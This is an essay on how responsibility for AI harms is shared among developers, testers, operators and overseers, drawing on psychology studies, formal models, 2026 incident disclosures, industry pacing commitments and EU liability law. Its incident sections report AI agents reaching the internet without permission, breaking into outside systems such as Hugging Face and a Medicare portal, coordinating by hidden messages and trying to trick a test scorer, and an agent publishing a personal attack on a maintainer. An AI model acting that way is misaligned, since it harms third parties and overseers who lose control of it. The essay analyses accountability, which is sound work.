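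In *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Ryad Titah describes his study of drivers who might have to take over from a self-driving car. The more the drivers trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take control. Most accepted that they were responsible when using such a car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over in an emergency. Titah concludes that many users may feel encouraged to shun the responsibility to intervene. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since trust in the car was what predicted inattention. But the study is a reason not to rely on signed statements in which every party accepts its responsibilities, because people can sincerely accept a responsibility and still not be ready to act on it.

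Felt responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided either. In the drone experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues, people left with a single option felt less responsible, but the developer's share did not grow. Some of the felt responsibility disappeared, which is worse for safety than a transfer would be.

Zimmerman's reply does not solve this problem, because an inspector who has learned that sharing responsibility does not reduce his own may still assume that the robot has caught the defect. Defenders of shared responsibility can answer instead that none of these experiments tested professionals or companies with separate written duties. The students at the intercom were strangers with no assigned job. A hospital that must count missed cancers every month, while the developer tests the system on unusual tumours, may be less likely to assume that the developer is doing the hospital's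 work.

The psychological claim is also a problem for the control view. A lone overseer has no colleague to rely on, but she shares the task with the machine, and the circuit-board study suggests that this alone can make her less attentive.

### The institutional claim: nobody to call to account

Nguyen and colleagues look for conditions under which nobody can achieve accountability. They searched a database in March 2026, screened 472 results, followed up citations and analysed 15 papers in detail. They then reread 27 interviews from their wider project. Thirteen of the interviewees were technical specialists, seven were lawyers or legal scholars, and seven worked on AI and society. They identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability and turned each into a question that an auditor could ask.

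One analysis divides the problem of many hands into four kinds. Responsibility can spread within one organisation, among the companies in a supply chain, or through AI agents that create further agents or train on one another's output. In the fourth kind, a powerful company can escape accountability by writing the rules that others use to judge it, which has more to do with the company's power than with the number of parties involved.

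These conditions also make one another worse. Each boundary between companies adds trade secrets and missing documents, which make faults harder to trace, and gives each company someone else to blame. One engineer compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined an AI developer saying "I am just using someone else's component."

The interviews also showed that many people who build or operate AI systems do not know about the professional standards that apply to them, a simpler problem that did not appear in any of the 15 papers. This weakens shared responsibility more directly than any philosophical argument, because a duty has little effect on someone who does not know about it.

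Nguyen and colleagues applied their questions to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents on one's own computer. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular Python library. After the project rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers. The agent had a human-sounding identity with its own blog and social media account, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. Hundreds of people had contributed to OpenClaw, another company supplied the underlying model, and the program's licence disclaimed all liability. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

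The researchers found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case. They acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system and relied on three public sources, so the score is weak evidence about AI in a bank or a hospital. Some of their answers are also debatable. For example, they count the absence of legal action as evidence that there was no legal person to sue, although the victim may have decided not to go to court.

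When Nguyen and colleagues claim that accountability can be impossible "regardless of effort", they mean only that no effort will succeed while the existing arrangement of people, systems and rules stays in place. They allow that changing the arrangement would resolve most of the conditions they describe. An organisation can deal with the problem of many hands internally by allocating responsibilities clearly and keeping track of who did what. No arrangement would make an AI system able to experience punishment or remorse, but that matters only to someone who wants to hold the system itself accountable, and most defenders of shared responsibility do not.

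The OpenClaw case supports this milder reading. Shambaugh had no answer in the first week mainly because the operator was anonymous, not because OpenClaw had many contributors. Requiring agents to be registered under a real name might have removed that obstacle. Whether anyone gets an answer also depends on who asks. Nguyen and colleagues point out that commercial secrecy can block journalists and the public without blocking a body that has the power to demand documents.

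### Having no one and having too many

A family that cannot get an answer may be facing either a responsibility gap or diffusion of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov (2025) define both in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. They count someone as responsible for a bad outcome if she had an action available that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. There is a responsibility gap if the outcome occurs and nobody had such an action, and diffusion if two or more people had one.

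In their example of diffusion, two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only because both do. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible, and each can blame the other. In their example of a gap, a prisoner on death row will be spared only if a clemency board and the state governor both support him. Both refuse, and he later turns out to be innocent. Neither could have saved him alone, so by this definition neither is responsible for his death.

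The same two patterns can appear when people oversee an AI system. If two operators each have a stop button that works alone, they are like the factories, and both are responsible when neither presses it. If the company requires both of them to press, they are like the board and the governor, and nobody may be responsible for a disaster. The AI Act's rule for identifying people at a distance requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is a case of diffusion, because either person can block a mistaken match and both are therefore responsible if it goes through.

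Changing the order in which people decide can sometimes close a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov imagine three dancers, Ann, Bob and Charles, who each have a red, a white and a blue costume. Their team is disqualified unless a man and a woman wear the same colour. If they dress separately and Ann matches neither man, there is a gap, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann dresses last and can see what the men are wearing, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. An organisation could imitate this by giving the final decision to one person who can see what everyone else has done. This works only if that person can also recognise a problem, and many overseers cannot. Changing the order would not help in the other two examples, because the governor could not overrule the board even if he decided last, and each factory would still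 have the power to save the fish.

Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking a large system for diffusion or gaps in responsibility is hard, even when everyone acts once and in a fixed order. No known method does this quickly in every case. A small table would be enough to check a system with only a hospital, a developer and a radiologist.

Jiang and Naumov define responsibility more narrowly than people usually do. They take the principle that a person is responsible only if she could have done otherwise from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in order to argue against it. They read "could have done otherwise" as the power to guarantee a different result. Neither Carol nor Dan could have prevented the overdetermined crash alone, so Jiang and Naumov would call it a gap, whereas Kiener says that both are fully answerable. The foggy crash would count as diffusion. A gap in this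 formal sense therefore does not prove that nobody owes the victims an answer.

### An impossibility theorem

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) argues that once AI agents become autonomous enough, no way of allocating responsibility among individuals can be satisfactory. Its theorem concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. In one example, a diagnostic system informs a system that recommends treatments, a doctor reviews the recommendation, and her updates go back to the diagnostic system.

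They require a satisfactory allocation to meet four conditions:

1. Only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
2. Nobody's share is greater than the probability with which she could have foreseen the outcome.
3. At least one share is more than trivial.
4. The shares add up to exactly 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by the degree, from 0 to 1, to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest score of any AI agent in the loop. They argue that some outcomes depend on how the whole loop behaves, and that no member can foresee these with a probability above 1 − A. If the loop has n members, their shares of responsibility can add up to at most n × (1 − A). The total has to reach 1, so a satisfactory allocation is impossible whenever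 A is greater than 1 − 1/n.

In a loop of three, the members' shares can cover all of the responsibility only if the score is no higher than about 0.67. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe an imaginary trading firm with a score of 0.621. Each member's share can be at most 0.379, so the total can reach 1.137, slightly more than the 1 required. If the score rises to 0.70, the maximum share falls to 0.30 and the total to 0.90, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility with nobody. They argue that audits and oversight boards cannot fix this unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

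The mathematics matters for oversight only if real organisations resemble the model. Some do have loops like those in the model, but the theorem does not apply where people review an AI system's work and send nothing back. Other assumptions in the model are harder to accept.

Tibebu and Shemtaga did not measure the autonomy of a working system. They ran their tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and they say these tests check only whether the model is consistent. The model also assumes that the feedback in a loop dies down. That may not be true of trading programs that drive one another into a flash crash, which are among the cases where people most want to know who is responsible.

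The model also leaves out important people, because it counts only members of the loop as affecting the outcomes that cause the trouble. In a real hospital, someone wrote the diagnostic software and someone decided to connect it to the treatment system. These people made the loop behave as it does, so they would count as contributors by any ordinary test.

The medical loop has a score of only 0.175, so each of its three members can take a share of responsibility of up to 0.825, and Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that a satisfactory allocation exists. But two of the three members are AI systems, and the loop leaves out the developer and the hospital's managers. If only humans can bear responsibility, only the doctor remains, and her maximum of 0.825 falls short of 1. Even this cautious arrangement would then have no satisfactory allocation under the model. It seems more sensible to include the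 developer and the managers than to conclude that nobody can be responsible for the patient.

The condition about foresight is doubtful too. A drunk driver is unlikely to kill anyone on a particular trip. If he does, he could have foreseen only a small chance of it, so the condition would give him a small share of the responsibility. Almost nobody judges drunk drivers this way. It is enough that he could see the danger and had no good reason to take the risk.

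Requiring the shares to add up to 1 treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves trace the impossibility to this requirement, and suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals. They also consider requiring a total below 1, but that still assumes there is a total to reach. If Zimmerman is right, there is no such total, so the missing tenth does not exist. The theorem is therefore a better argument against dividing responsibility than against sharing it.

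### Too many people to ask

Zimmerman's reply, that any number of people may each be fully responsible, defeats the moral claim and, with it, the theorem. But it would not have helped Shambaugh find out who those people were or make them reply in the week when nobody could find the operator.

Kiener accepts that this is a serious problem, since there may be too many answerable people to hear from and no just way to pick a few. He still thinks this dilemma is an improvement on the idea of a responsibility gap, because it shows where to look for a solution. The solution would be either a practical way to hear from everyone or a fair way to choose a few.

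Collecting answers and choosing whom to ask first may both be easier than Kiener suggests. On his own account an answer can be a few sentences long, and a company could collect 50 of them in a week. Finding out who did what and checking whether the answers are true is harder, because it takes an investigator with access to the records. The choice doesn't have to be arbitrary either, since Kiener himself says that it may be appropriate to approach those with more responsibility first. After the Tempe crash, for instance, the family could reasonably have started with the managers who cut the crew to one person, without treating them as the only people responsible, and then turned to the people who designed the alert.

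But before an accident happens, somebody has to settle the order in which the parties will be held responsible. Afterwards, every party has a reason to argue that another should come first, and the victims are usually in the worst position to know who is right. Kiener's suggestion that a party volunteer to be held responsible could solve this, but a company can wait to see how bad the harm is before deciding whether to volunteer.

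### The trouble with a single culprit

An article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East argues that insisting on one responsible person leaves the causes of the harm in place, even if it is an obvious remedy when sharing responsibility makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. It cites Boeing, where Dennis Muilenburg's successor promised to change the culture but the failures of quality and safety continued. It makes a similar complaint about Tempe, where the official investigation documented Uber's design decisions and safety culture at length, but the courts and the public gave them much less attention than they gave the driver.

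One company's history cannot show that dismissing leaders never works. The two 737 MAX crashes involved flight software and the 2024 accident involved a panel, so their immediate causes differed. They may have shared a weakness in how Boeing managed safety, which replacing the chief executive evidently did not fix. Boeing might also have done even worse if it had kept Muilenburg.

The example separates a single culprit from a single point of contact, two roles that the objection tends to merge. When a single culprit takes the blame, other people may feel free to stop looking for causes. A single point of contact has to reply when somebody asks, but can also be obliged to name everyone else who was involved. The institutional claim is a good argument for having a point of contact, but it does not support the idea that only one person should bear the blame.

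Even a point of contact may not be enough. Boeing had a publicly known chief executive throughout. When a company has a named leader, victims and regulators know where to send their questions, but that does not ensure that the answers are true or that anyone checks whether the company has made the repairs it promised.

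## How AI companies have shared responsibility for incidents and for pace

In the summer of 2026 several AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had entered the computer systems of outside organisations. In most of these cases more than one company could have taken responsibility for the harm, so they help show what happens when companies share responsibility. The incidents also revived a dispute about strategic responsibility, meaning responsibility for deciding which AI systems to build, when to release them and how fast to proceed.

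### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well some of its models could exploit security weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some private data.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents, and it admitted its part on 21 July.

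No outside firm had set up the test, so OpenAI had nobody obvious to share the blame with. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mostly describes the company's own failures. Its training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and it had not run its usual monitors on this test. Staff had also failed to pass on warnings. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

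OpenAI had the power to stop its agents. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that staff began shutting down the test less than six hours after the alert of 19 July. In May, however, the people who saw the odd behaviour were apparently not those who would have had to act on it. Control requires both power and knowledge, and at OpenAI different people had each. This counts in favour of the control view, since the harm came when nobody was in a position to stop the agents, but it is also an example of the problem of many hands within a single company.

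Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap applies only to harm that could not have been foreseen. OpenAI wrote, correctly, that its agents in this case had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed", but a team at the company had watched a milder version of the same behaviour about six weeks earlier.

OpenAI's remedies combine control and shared responsibility. It extended its monitoring, and it now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also promised to decide which teams must respond, who may pause or restart a run, and who tells the organisations affected. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, and the next incident may look different.

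Outsiders checked part of this account. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR also stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

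This is more scrutiny than most companies accept, and METR praised OpenAI for it. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, a choice Uber did not have when the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash. The warnings of late May and the response to the outage both fall outside those dates, so the public account of why nobody acted on the warnings comes from OpenAI. Forlini noted that OpenAI had also left out the instructions it gave the agents, and did not reply when asked about them.

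METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, the investigations would examine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

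### Four developers and one testing company

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations. In one case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems.

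These tests took place in an environment built by Irregular, an Israeli security company that tests models for several large developers. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's machines were online. Anthropic blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It listed checks either company could have made, such as testing the connections beforehand or watching the logs during the test, and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

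That sentence shows Anthropic taking on responsibility without dividing it. Anthropic did not deny that Irregular had made a mistake, but it did not use the mistake to reduce its own obligations. The promise covers only repairs and does not mention compensation for the three organisations. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summed up the cause as "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". This brief summary left out Anthropic's own part in the cause.

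Irregular's tests also included OpenAI models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one model had exploited a real website, which the model had misidentified as part of the exercise. The company attributed this to a misconfiguration in the testing environment and said it would review how it agrees scope, internet access and stopping conditions with outside testers.

Meta's case came out the same week. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* reported that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems, and that Meta said a configuration error by the testing firm had given the model internet access. According to insider.gr's *Η Irregular στο επίκεντρο των περιστατικών με «ανεξέλεγκτα» μοντέλα AI*, a spokesperson said Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective once it had all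 the facts. Meta's explanation was probably correct, but it does not cover what Meta had done to check the environment before putting its model there.

Google said nothing publicly until September, when it confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, during tests by Irregular. According to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relayed a report in The Guardian, Google had thought a public statement unnecessary because the companies had suffered no damage. Google had made sure the companies were told, and its security vice-president, Heather Adkins, said the model had stopped in all three cases.

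Google's argument has some merit, because if the duty to answer is owed to victims, Google had answered to the right people. But other developers were using the same testing company, and the governments deciding how to regulate these tests also had an interest in knowing how often the tests went wrong.

### Irregular's side

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, Irregular accepts that it made internet access available by mistake and that its staff gave a fictional target the name of a real website. It promises better monitoring and clearer records of what it has agreed with each customer. It also explains that nobody noticed the problem because it arose in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and in tests where the agents are supposed to behave like attackers. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, are consistent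 with that rate.

The two companies disagree about how many incidents there were. Irregular says the disclosures all go back to "a single evaluation scenario" and are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular may be counting by cause and Anthropic by victim, but that does not explain why they disagree about the number of scenarios. The Record noted that Irregular had not said how many incidents there were, and quoted Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found "a lot of marketing spin" in the post.

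Irregular was also slow to say who was affected. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company had declined to say whether other clients had experienced the same problem. A week later, Irregular said it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers" before publishing, but Google had not yet commented publicly. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Google did comment, Irregular confirmed that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, but its August statement would have led readers to think the list of affected companies was complete.

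By November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, was taking the blame fairly plainly. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure and said the company had fixed the problem the same day.

Constantin observes that four developers losing control of four models would be evidence of what the models can do, while one badly configured test would point to a problem with managing suppliers. The second reading is better supported, and it should worry believers in shared responsibility more, because a developer and a specialist tester could both have checked whether the machines were online and neither did so in time. This resembles the inspectors who found fewer defects on circuit boards when they thought a robot had already checked them. But nobody has shown that the same psychology was at work, and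 it may be that nobody had written down whose job it was to check.

A test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute offers a comparison. The institute deliberately gave agents internet access in the test, which began on 25 July, and some of them went beyond the limits it had set. Its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI reported that the institute counted 19 events, two involving an OpenAI model, and named a gap in its own instructions as a possible cause. The institute set the limits, watched the test and could end it. It still did not prevent the events, but it did not have to negotiate with a partner to establish what had gone wrong.

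### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. This case also involved no tester. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages, which a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November.

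The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Services Australia staff noticed the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity bodies heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

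OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. The messages also show government staff worrying that the company would announce the breach before ministers were ready to. One organisation had a duty to report the harm to the other, which had a duty to report it to its own government, and both sent the news through routine channels.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had written to technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits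 response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Kwon also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. This is sound advice for the future, because other people will use agents to break into websites on purpose, though critics could hear it as blaming the victim. It would have been an excuse if Kwon had offered it as a reason to blame OpenAI less, but he had already apologised and said that the breach should not have happened.

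Kwon said that by the time of the hearing OpenAI was telling affected organisations about incidents at once, even when it did not yet understand what had happened, and that the week before it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. The government had set up a taskforce and was examining whether the Medicare breach had broken Australian law. It was also considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome.

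| Case | Who ran the test | How the developer found out | When the public learned of the developer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI | Its own alert, 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI and a website | Irregular | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta and one company | Irregular | From Irregular, late July | Early August |
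| Google and three companies | Irregular | From Irregular, late July | September |
| OpenAI and Medicare | OpenAI | Its own review, by 12 August | Late September |

Victims often could not have started the process themselves. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, and Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered its breach without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face did notice, but could not at first tell who was responsible. Accountability therefore depended on the party with the most to lose from it. Some of these companies told the public within about a week of finding out, while others took more than a month. The number of companies involved does not explain the difference, because OpenAI acted alone in both its quickest disclosure and its slowest.

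### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

The time pressure Lahav mentions depends on developers' decisions. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests before a release. It does not say who sets that deadline, but a developer decides when to release its own model and could give its testers another month. The usual objection is that a rival would use that month to get ahead.

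Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, makes this objection precise. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to develop AI slowly, with time for safety work, or fast. In each box below, A's result comes first, and a higher number is better for the company. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
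| A goes slowly | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B goes slowly, company A gets 3 by going slowly and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going slowly and 2 by going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had gone slowly. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how a manager can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still speed up their own company.

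The conclusion depends on the numbers, however. Going fast can set back the company that does it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of its training and moved staff to safety work, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Suppose such setbacks reduce the reward for going fast against a slow rival from 4 to 2.5. A would then prefer to go slowly if B did too, since 3 is more than 2.5, but would still go fast if B went fast. Each company could therefore slow down without sacrificing anything, as long as it was confident that the other would too.

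Repetition can have a similar effect. If the companies choose again every year, with the original numbers, and B responds to one fast year from A by going fast in every later year, then A gains 1 point in the first year by going fast and loses 1 point in each year after that. If A values each year at a fraction d of the year before, its later losses are worth d + d² + d³ and so on, or d/(1 − d). This is at least as large as the gain of 1 whenever d is at least one half, so a company that cares even moderately about the future should go slowly. The reasoning fails if B cannot see what A is doing, or if a single year's lead is enough to win permanently, which some people in the industry may believe.

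The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. Hugging Face and Services Australia bore some of the consequences of OpenAI's testing but had no say in its speed. Showing that going fast is best for A therefore does not show that it is permissible. If Zimmerman is right that other people's wrongdoing excuses nobody, B's recklessness does not reduce A's responsibility for its own. A defender of A can reply that the public would be no safer if A alone slowed down, because B would build the dangerous system instead. This is a serious argument when it is true, but it needs evidence about B each time, and A has an obvious interest in believing it.

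### Anthropic's change of policy

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling the risks of more capable models, Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. A new version, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Its remaining unilateral commitments were to publish plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

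In the table's terms, Anthropic first promised to go slowly, then promised to do so only if it would not lose the lead. There is a reasonable case for the change. If the most careful company stops and the others do not, the least careful ones will decide what the most advanced systems are like. A promise that a company expects to break under pressure also has little value, and withdrawing it beforehand may be more honest.

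Competition is most dangerous, and a pause most useful, when several companies are close together, but then none of them has the significant lead that the condition requires. If all of them adopted Anthropic's rule, none would have to pause, and each could truthfully point to the others. Anthropic would presumably also judge for itself whether it had a lead. This is the clearest case in which sharing responsibility for pace has given a company an excuse, although Anthropic announced the excuse in advance and anyone can criticise it.

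In February 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, which turned out to be too pessimistic. In August, OpenAI interrupted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI did not need any rival to agree first. The pause shows that "we cannot slow down alone" is too strong as a general claim, but it was short and followed a public disaster, so it does not show that a company could hold back for a year.

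### Calls to pace the frontier

Some critics wanted much more than two weeks. According to Antena 3, US Senator Bernie Sanders called on the companies to suspend development, arguing that the incidents showed they could no longer control their own models. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* had appeared in July, but it does not by itself bind any company.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what anyone else did, but left the pace of development to coordination with others.

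ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. It also reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right", but that post did not commit xAI to anything.

This exchange went better than one would expect from the payoff table, since one company moved first and its main rival followed instead of taking advantage. But letting evaluators into the building is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so the exchange is weak evidence that companies would follow one another in slowing down. The evaluators may matter more because, with access to both companies, they could tell each what the other is doing, which companies need to know before they can reward one another for going slowly. However,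 METR's six days at OpenAI, on dates OpenAI had chosen, would not be enough to verify the speed of a whole research programme.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, instead implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). On this view, companies don't need an agreement if each delays its own unsafe models. The position appeals to anyone worried that sharing responsibility dilutes it, because it leaves every developer fully responsible for its own releases. But when a company decides on delays case by case, outsiders have no commitment to hold it to next time. Zuckerberg's rivals could also reply that Meta lost less by delaying than they would have, since it was already behind.

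### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Donald Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

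Signing together helps the companies because no company is put at a disadvantage by hiring an auditor if every competitor pays for one too. This removes the reason for going fast given in the table. The accord also gives each signatory a duty that people can describe and check, because it is easier to establish whether a company has an external auditor than whether it has shown enough concern for safety.

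The agreement's weakness is that a company that breaks its word faces no certain consequence. If an auditor reports that a company's controls are poor, the board committee can still decide to go ahead. A company could also appoint the auditor, set up the committee and still build as fast as it had planned. On pace, the signatories have made only separate promises. OpenAI has said that it will hold back capabilities when its safeguards fall behind, and Anthropic has said that it will pause if it is far enough ahead.

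## Legal rules that make several parties answer

A company that breaks a law risks a court order, not just the embarrassment of breaking its word under the White House accord. But legal force alone does not solve the problem of many hands. A statute can cover every firm in a supply chain and still divide liability so badly that the victim goes uncompensated and each firm finds it cheaper to leave safety to the others.

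### Three firms and one loss

Suppose three firms together supply an AI system that has a 40 percent chance of causing a loss of 9 million. Each firm can lower that chance by 10 percentage points by spending 0.4 million on a precaution, such as further testing. Each precaution saves 0.9 million on average (10 percent of 9 million), so all three are worth the money.

If the law always splits the loss equally, a firm pays 3 million whenever the harm occurs. Its own precaution then saves it only 0.3 million on average and costs 0.4 million, so no firm takes precautions. Each pays 1.2 million on average, but would pay only 0.7 million if they all took precautions. The rule for splitting the loss thus creates another prisoner's dilemma. The firms may know exactly what they are responsible for, and even feel it strongly, but taking precautions still loses them money.

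Now suppose that only careless firms pay, and that the three split the loss equally if all were careful. The table shows one firm's average cost in millions under each of the two rules, including the cost of the precaution if the firm takes it.

| The other two firms | Equal split, firm careful | Equal split, firm careless | Careless pay, firm careful | Careless pay, firm careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
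| Both careless | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| One careless | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.35 |
| Both careful | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Under an equal split of liability, a firm always saves 0.1 million by being careless. If careless firms pay instead, a firm saves at least 0.8 million by taking care, whatever the others do.

A rule based on fault is little use to a victim if the firm at fault has no money. Even if three firms each owe an equal, separate share of a 9 million loss, the victim gets only 6 million when one of them is insolvent. Joint and several liability lets the victim claim the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, so the victim gets 9 million as long as one of them can pay it. The firm that paid can then seek "contribution" from the others. A legal system can combine joint liability, which protects the victim, with contribution according to fault, which preserves each firm's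 incentive to take care.

Solvent firms can fairly complain that if the insolvent firm was the only careless one, two careful firms must pay 4.5 million each and will recover nothing. The best reply is that somebody innocent has to bear the loss, and the firms, unlike the victim, chose their partner.

Firms still have an incentive to be careful when one partner is careless and insolvent. A solvent firm's average cost is then 1.3 million if both solvent firms are careful, and 2.7 million if it is careless and the other is careful. Either solvent firm would even gain by paying 0.4 million for the insolvent firm's precaution, because doing so would save it 0.45 million. Joint liability therefore gives firms a reason to oversee one another, although a small firm can rarely inspect a large developer's work. It may also lead firms to avoid small or new partners.

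### The Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes businesses that supply defective products jointly and severally liable. It counts software as a product and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Victims must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

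In the earlier example, a patient died because a radiologist deferred to an AI system. If the system was defective, the family could claim the full loss from the company that made it. The company could not pay less by blaming the radiologist, because another person's act or omission does not reduce what a liable business owes the victim, although the victim's own fault may. If the defect was in a component the company had bought from another firm and built into its system, the family could claim from either firm.

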